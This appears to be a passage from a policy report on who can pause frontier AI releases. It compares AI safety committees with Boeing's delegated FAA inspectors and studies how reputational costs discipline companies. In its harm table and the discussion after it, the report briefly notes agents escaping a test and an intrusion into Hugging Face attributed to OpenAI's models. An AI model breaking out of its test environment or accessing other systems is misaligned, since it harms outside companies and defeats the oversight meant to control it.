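| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Executives | No independent body publicly identified |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the group. That would give employees a veto over a chief executive who influences their careers, so they might seldom use it. Requiring every override to go to Kolter's committee before release would fit OpenAI's structure better.

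At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment of a model's risks is adequate. But according to Sharma, the board and the trust must both approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway. This gives outsiders control over the argument that a company racing its rivals would be most tempted to use, and it gives the trust a direct say in some releases. However, the rule belongs to the voluntary policy that Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring release decisions to go to the board.

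Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names the committee's two members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run large organisations and have other demands on their attention.

Google DeepMind has internal councils that review safety, but the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body, if any, can halt a release independently of executives. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. DeepMind is part of a listed company with no special duty to the public, so its restraint depends on its own leaders and Google's.

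A company can bypass a safety committee even when everyone accepts that the committee's approval is necessary. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without that approval. The public learned of it in 2024, when a former OpenAI employee told the *New York Times*. Microsoft first denied the account and then confirmed it.

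Sharma proposes some practical tests for a company's power to pause. Its rules should name who can order a pause and who can override one, require the reasons to be recorded before the release, and set consequences for managers who go ahead without permission. The finance chief should also calculate what a 90-day delay would cost. According to Zinner, Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026, or about $17 billion per 90 days if spread evenly. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, so it could pay those bills even without revenue from models already on the market. For now, a shortage of cash would not justify skipping a pause. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

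### Boeing's delegated inspectors

AI developers' committees have too short a record to show how they hold up under years of commercial pressure, but aviation has relied on insiders for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets employees of aircraft makers carry out many of the checks needed to certify a design because it does not have enough engineers to do everything itself. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending this delegation would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

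The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at a company to act for it, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the FAA authorised the company as a whole. Boeing then chose the employees who would act for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees. The Boeing employees had inside information and legal authority, but their pay and promotion depended on the company whose work they approved.

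Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The original version worked only at high speed, but in 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to repeatedly push down the noses of a Lion Air jet and an Ethiopian Airlines jet. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

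People at Boeing had known important facts that did not reach the officials who needed them. The House transportation committee's 2020 report and Boeing's 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors describe several:

- In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.
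- In 2013 Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's delegates agreed.
- In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, discovered that MCAS now operated at low speeds. The FAA group that set training requirements did not know this, and Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group. MCAS was left out of the pilots' manuals.

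A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022, and some other FAA staff knew about the change. An international review led by a former US safety official found that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments, through groups that did not share what they knew with each other. Boeing also had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator time.

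In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. This suggests that many people whom the public relied on to object thought they might suffer for it. The survey doesn't prove that pressure caused the MCAS failures, since some engineers may simply have believed that pilots would react in time.

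### Reforms after the crashes

Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA can still delegate work to people selected by manufacturers, but it must approve each of them and provide advisers they can talk to directly. Managers who interfere with these delegates face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, including software that can act without a pilot's command, and the FAA must examine new critical features itself before delegating work on them.

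These changes helped but did not remove the pressure. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's new structure had reduced opportunities for retaliation without eliminating them. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. It alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX to keep to the delivery schedule, although the delegate had found that the plane did not meet standards.

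No AI developer's safety staff have protection comparable to that of a Boeing delegate, who has official status, a contact at the regulator and legal protection from interference. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group report to a manager, and the dismissals of October 2026 have left some colleagues unsure what they may tell outsiders. California's SB 53 protects certain reports of danger, but it does not give anyone inside a developer the authority to withhold approval.

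### Why insiders are still necessary

The Boeing case also provides the best argument for internal oversight. The company had the worrying simulator result in 2012, six years before the first crash and before it had built any 737 MAX. An outside inspector of the finished aircraft would have come too late to change the design cheaply. AI developers likewise decide what to train a model to do, and which safeguards to turn off during a test, long before an auditor or a customer sees anything. An insider can object when changing the decision takes only a meeting, rather than delaying or cancelling a launch.

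Insiders can also act on a suspicion, such as by asking for another week of tests because a result looks odd, while an outside critic needs evidence that will persuade the public. Oversight by insiders may work well much of the time. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person, and delegated engineers approved much of the work on the planes those airlines flew. Training, air traffic control and accident investigation deserve much of the credit, so the record shows only that flying can be very safe when approvals are delegated.

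Outsiders have difficulty distinguishing successful oversight from no oversight. If a careful committee would object to one release in ten, there is still a 28% chance that it would raise no objection in a year with 12 releases, so outsiders could not easily tell it from a timid one. Developers could make the difference easier to see by publishing how many releases their committees examined, delayed or opposed, and how often executives overruled them. They could also agree that any override goes automatically to a regulator before release, with the objector's reasons attached, which would make it harder for an executive to prevail through seniority alone.

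## What a lost reputation costs, and who imposes the cost

An executive who wants to overrule a safety committee can calculate what a delay would cost, but will find it harder to predict what the company would lose if outsiders learned of the decision. Economists have estimated such losses in other industries, mostly from share prices, and found that they depend heavily on whom the misconduct harmed.

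### Measuring the loss from share prices

Reputational loss is the value a company loses because its counterparties trust it less, apart from fines and damages. Researchers can rarely observe every customer, lender and recruit who asks for better terms, so they use an event study, which infers the expected cost from the company's share price when the news breaks:

1. They find the day on which the public first learned of the misconduct.
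2. They estimate how the share price would have moved without the news. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. If the market falls 1% and the share falls 5%, the news accounts for a fall of 3.8%.
3. They subtract fines, damages and other legal costs.
4. If the company had published false accounts, they also subtract the amount by which those accounts had inflated its value. Investors would lose that amount once the truth came out, even if they trusted the company as much as before.

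The economist Jonathan Karpoff illustrated the method with the photocopier maker Xerox in *Does Reputation Work to Discipline Corporate Misconduct?* (2012). In 2002 the SEC accused Xerox of inflating its profits between 1997 and 2000. Karpoff's market values imply that the false accounts had made the company look $1.139 billion more valuable than it was (his text prints $1.039 billion, apparently by mistake). He subtracted this overvaluation and the legal penalties from the fall in share value, which left a reputational loss of $3.33 billion, nearly three times the overvaluation.

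Reputational loss is what remains after the other estimates are subtracted, so any errors in those estimates carry over into it. It can also include costs unrelated to trust. For example, a company that has to give up a profitable but forbidden practice loses future income even if its customers never hear about the case.

### Misconduct that harms customers or investors

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) applied this method to all 585 actions that US authorities brought over false accounts from 1978 to 2002. The companies lost an average of 38% of their market value as the news came out. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $380 million. About $93 million of it would be the correction of the earlier inflation, $33 million the expected legal penalties, and $253 million lost reputation. The reputational loss was over 7.5 times all the legal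 penalties combined.

When the authorities caught a company inflating its value, the company lost each inflated dollar plus another $3.08. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate was that a corporate fraud has a one-in-three chance of being exposed. At those odds, the expected extra loss is only about $1 per inflated dollar. The managers responsible may also have sold their own shares before the fraud was exposed.

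Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that depended more on implicit contracts, which are understandings that no written agreement fully covers. AI developers have many of these. A business that builds a product on a developer's model relies on the developer to keep the model available, protect confidential data, and be truthful about the model's weaknesses. A developer that deceived such customers could therefore expect a heavy reputational loss.

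Reputational damage is hard to measure in US cases because the news often emerges over several years, through rumours, an investigation, charges and private lawsuits. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) avoids this problem by using British cases. Until 2011, Britain's financial regulators normally announced a case only when it was over, together with the fine. Shareholder lawsuits were also very rare, so investors learned almost everything on a single day.

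The researchers started with 341 announcements and kept the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then removed cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown, the company had changed hands, or other news could have moved the share price. This left 40 cases, which they divided according to who had suffered.

| | Customers or investors harmed | Only outsiders harmed |
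|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Examples | Mis-selling financial products, telling shareholders important news late | Weak checks against money laundering, trading to manipulate share prices |
| Average fine, as a share of the company's value | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Average compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Average change in share price over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Average reputational loss | 2.31% | None |

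Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation combined. But the whole loss came from companies that had harmed their customers or investors. Companies that had harmed only outsiders paid larger fines on average and suffered no measurable loss of reputation. Their share prices rose slightly, but that could easily be due to chance.

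Fourteen cases are not many, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Armour and colleagues also found no sign that lost profits from the forbidden activities explained the result. Larger companies lost a smaller share of their value, possibly because investors already knew more about them. This matters for AI because several developers are among the world's most valuable companies. The losses may also be smaller for less serious misconduct, since an earlier study of a broad range of corporate lawsuits found less reputational damage.

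### Misconduct that harms outsiders

Pollution is a larger test, because most of its victims have no dealings with the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the fall in companies' share values with the legal penalties they paid. The two were similar in size, and the paper concluded that polluters are disciplined mainly by the law and little by reputation.

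*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, reports a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with penalties known for 148. The first report of an allegation reduced the company's share value by an average of 1.69%. The average fine or damages award was $13.2 million, and complying with the law or cleaning up the damage cost an average of $93.6 million. When the researchers excluded cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the fall in share value remained as possible reputational loss, but they could not distinguish this from zero.

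Mirova points out that the data end before social media and large-scale sustainable investing, which might have made customers and investors less forgiving. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the original result and, in more recent cases, again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to companies' market values, so the main deterrent had become weaker.

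The likely explanation is that people who don't deal with a company can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. A customer who discovers that a bank has cheated him can move his account. A family that lives downstream from a polluting factory may never have bought anything from its owner. The factory's customers still receive what they paid for, perhaps at a lower price because the company spent less on treating its waste. To punish the company, they would have to give up a good supplier.

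Where reputation doesn't deter harm, legal penalties have to be large enough to do so. In the environmental cases with known penalties, the fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value. The same share of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion valuation would be roughly $32 billion. The comparison is rough, because penalties usually take a smaller share of a large company's value, but $32 billion is far more than the maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

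### Which AI harms would cost a developer business

The same test can be applied to harms from AI by asking whether the people who suffer can take business away from the developer.

| Harm | Who suffers | Likely loss of business |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a bank's staff wrong figures | The customer | Large |
| A developer leaks its customers' confidential documents | Customers | Large |
| A developer hides a serious incident from shareholders | Investors | Large |
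| A search tool makes false claims about a local business | The business, which may not use the tool | Small |
| An image generator makes sexual pictures of real people | The people in the pictures | Small, unless users or advertisers object |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital | The hospital and its patients | Small |
| Agents escape from a test and break into another company | The other company | Depends on what customers infer |
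| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Large numbers of people, including customers | Large, but too late |

Many of the harms that safety frameworks address are in the lower half of the table. A developer that relied on reputation alone would have good reason to prevent wrong answers and data leaks, and much less reason to prevent crimes against people who never use its products.

Harm to outsiders can still affect sales if customers learn something about the product from it. A bank that lets OpenAI's agents work inside its network might take the Hugging Face intrusion as a warning that the agents could misbehave there too. The intrusion makes little practical difference to a student who uses ChatGPT to revise an essay. Business customers are therefore more likely than consumers to react to this kind of accident.

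There is no sign that consumers left ChatGPT in large numbers after the intrusion. Nine days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, using internal company data, that the chatbot was close to a billion weekly users. It has since passed that number, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the intrusion, and user numbers are weak evidence about business contracts. But this is roughly what one would expect from the environmental studies when the victim is an outsider.

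### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

Consumers had reacted much more strongly to a different decision by OpenAI earlier that year. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", which could have included surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out the company's technology within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

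Altman argued that OpenAI's agreement contained the same core limits that Anthropic had demanded, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance. Many users didn't accept this, or objected to the deal anyway. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks the use of apps:

- On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before, which means that they almost quadrupled.
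- One-star reviews of the app rose 775% that day.
- ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday.
- Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, when it reached the top of Apple's US App Store.

The rise in uninstalls had a smaller effect on OpenAI than it suggests. Sensor Tower did not report how many people deleted the app, and even a fourfold increase is small if few people delete it on a normal day. Despite the weekend's losses, ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2% below the previous week's level, and its worldwide mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

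The boycott's organisers claimed that over 1.5 million people had signed a pledge to delete ChatGPT by 5 March, when the app had 900 million weekly users, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). If every signature came from a real user who kept the pledge, ChatGPT would have lost one user in 600. A later claim of 2.5 million participants is even harder to interpret. It combined pledges, social media shares and data on app use, according to the Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*, so it may have counted some people more than once.

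### What remained by the summer

The protest lasted longer than one weekend. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports, using later Sensor Tower data, that ChatGPT uninstalls peaked in the week of 9–15 March at roughly 200% above their usual level. Many of the people who left appeared to switch to Claude. But Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT led every day after that until the June report, though by a much smaller margin than before the dispute.

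Claude's share of the US market rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. That month, ChatGPT became the fastest mobile app to reach a billion monthly users, but it was losing market share because the market was growing faster. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, put ChatGPT's share in May at 46.4%, Google's Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%.

The boycott explains only part of this shift. Gemini gained too, although Google wasn't involved in the contract dispute. Claude had been climbing the App Store rankings since Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements earlier in February, and Huang found that the company spent almost 13 times as much on US advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* also credits several product launches for Claude's growth among businesses. The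 dispute probably led many people to find Claude sooner, but nobody has measured how many stayed because of it.

Even so, the boycott is an exception to the pattern in the event studies, and it shows that customers will sometimes punish a company for what it does to others. OpenAI's contract had not harmed the people who deleted ChatGPT, and many of them were protesting on behalf of people whom the military might watch or attack.

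Customers will not necessarily leave after a safety breach. OpenAI announced the contract itself, so nobody had to uncover it. The choice was easy to understand, and a rival had just publicly made the opposite one. Switching to Claude was also easy. Politics played a part too. Axios notes that some users cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. When a developer quietly drops a test, its customers have none of these prompts to leave, and they may have no evidence that its competitors are more careful.

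### A customer that punished restrictions

Anthropic gained consumers from the dispute but lost the Pentagon as a customer because it insisted on keeping its restrictions. The Pentagon considered a supplier that refused some lawful uses unreliable, so the dispute damaged Anthropic's reputation there while improving it with others. Fear of losing trust makes a company do what its counterparties want, and an important customer may want fewer limits.

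A government can also do more than an ordinary customer. A business that dislikes Anthropic's terms can buy from someone else, but the Pentagon's label also barred other companies from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Defense Department.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security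 tasks, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, Constantin reported in October (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The company argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360 (*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

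If the designation stands, other developers will know that restricting military use can lose them federal business. Anthropic's experience also shows that a large company can survive the loss, since its public share sale still went ahead in November. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might have had to give in.

### Employees

Few customers can hurt a frontier developer as much as its employees can, because its best researchers are hard to replace. Employees also know more about its conduct than customers do. During the Pentagon dispute, more than 600 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT*. Signing a letter puts limited pressure on an employer unless the signers are prepared to leave.

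OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023, but they used the threat against the board that was supposed to oversee Sam Altman. Many employees are also shareholders. A researcher with $5 million in company shares loses $250,000 if a scandal reduces their value by 5%. That gives the researcher a reason to prevent misconduct, but also to keep quiet about it once it has happened.

Evidence from other industries suggests that employers respond most when staff are the victims. In *Hacking corporate reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) found that after hackers stole companies' data, wages rose by up to $1,200 per worker, but only when the breach had exposed employees' own records. Staff at an AI developer may care more about harm to outsiders than the average office worker does, but it is unknown whether enough of them would resign over a safety breach.

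### Investors and event studies of AI failures

Investors can sell their shares or, more damagingly, refuse to provide new money. But there have been few chances to measure how investors react to safety failures at AI developers. OpenAI is privately owned, so it has no daily share price. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026. Google and Meta have long been listed, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so even a serious AI failure may hardly move their share prices.

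A fall in the share price may also have little to do with safety. In February 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. The error harmed almost nobody, but investors probably feared that Google was falling behind OpenAI and Microsoft. That reaction might have led a company to hurry its next model.

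*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) is an event study of AI failures at five US companies. The companies' shares lost an average of 21.04% in the short term, and the wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. The first figure is remarkably high, but one company can dominate an average of five. Four losses of 5% and one of 85% would average 21%. The companies were also users of AI in finance, where a failure can directly harm clients. The study is therefore weak evidence of what a frontier developer would lose after harming people who are not its clients.

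Losses are smaller in much larger samples from outside AI. Akey and colleagues found that share values fell by 1–1.5% around both data breaches and a broader set of 2,700 damaging events, including environmental and social controversies. Customers also became more likely to leave after the broader events. This qualifies the earlier finding that reputation matters only when counterparties suffer, although part of the fall in share value may reflect expected legal costs. Even if the whole fall came from lost reputation, a 1.5% loss would be small compared with the savings from avoiding an expensive safety measure.

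### Repairing a reputation without repairing the conduct

A company that loses trust can try to win it back by correcting the fault. Akey and colleagues found that companies improved their computer security after a data breach. But the companies also gave an average of $1.85 million more to charity each year for four years, and became more likely to set up a charitable foundation. Political contributions rose too, particularly at companies with large government contracts.

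Such spending can be much cheaper than the loss it is meant to repair. If a company worth $10 billion loses 1% of its value, its shareholders lose $100 million, whereas four years of extra donations cost $7.4 million. The donations may do good, but they don't make the product safer. Companies aimed their efforts at the counterparties they had upset, with consumer businesses spending more on social programmes and government contractors spending more on politics.

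An AI developer could respond to a scandal by paying for safety research at universities, advertising its good works or lobbying officials. Some of that might reduce risk, but a developer under pressure has a financial reason to choose the remedy that the people and companies it does business with will notice. If they cannot see how it tests its unreleased models, improving those tests may do less for its reputation than setting up a charitable foundation.

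### The ceiling on the penalty

No penalty can take more from a company than the company has. The economist Steven Shavell explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company takes too little care when it could cause more damage than it can pay for, because it will not bear the full cost of the harm. It also has too much incentive to engage in the dangerous activity at all.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and its models have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. A precaution that halved that chance would save the world an expected $50 billion a year, but it would save the developer only $5 billion, because the developer can lose no more than its own value. If the precaution costs $20 billion a year, a company that considers only its own money will not take it, even though the benefit to the world is two and a half times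 the cost.

The incentive is weaker still for a company with less to lose. For a developer worth $10 billion, the same precaution is worth only $50 million a year. A developer falling behind its rivals may therefore be the most willing to take risks. Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims, but only up to the sum insured.

These examples assume that a catastrophe would destroy the company completely. Loss of trust alone might not do that, because the company's data centres would keep some value. The people who make the decisions can also lose less money than the company can. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and an executive may already have sold shares worth a fortune. But executives and employees have families and consciences, and a large enough catastrophe could kill them too. Fear of that may restrain them more than any financial loss, if they believe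 the danger is real.

Customers also punish a company only after the harm. With ordinary product failures, this can still protect people, because companies see what happened to a careless rival and improve. Catastrophes are too rare for companies to learn this way in time. If a developer accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, an executive who stays for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before one happens. To change that executive's decisions, customers and investors would have to punish the company for near misses and skipped precautions while its products still work well and nobody they know has been hurt.
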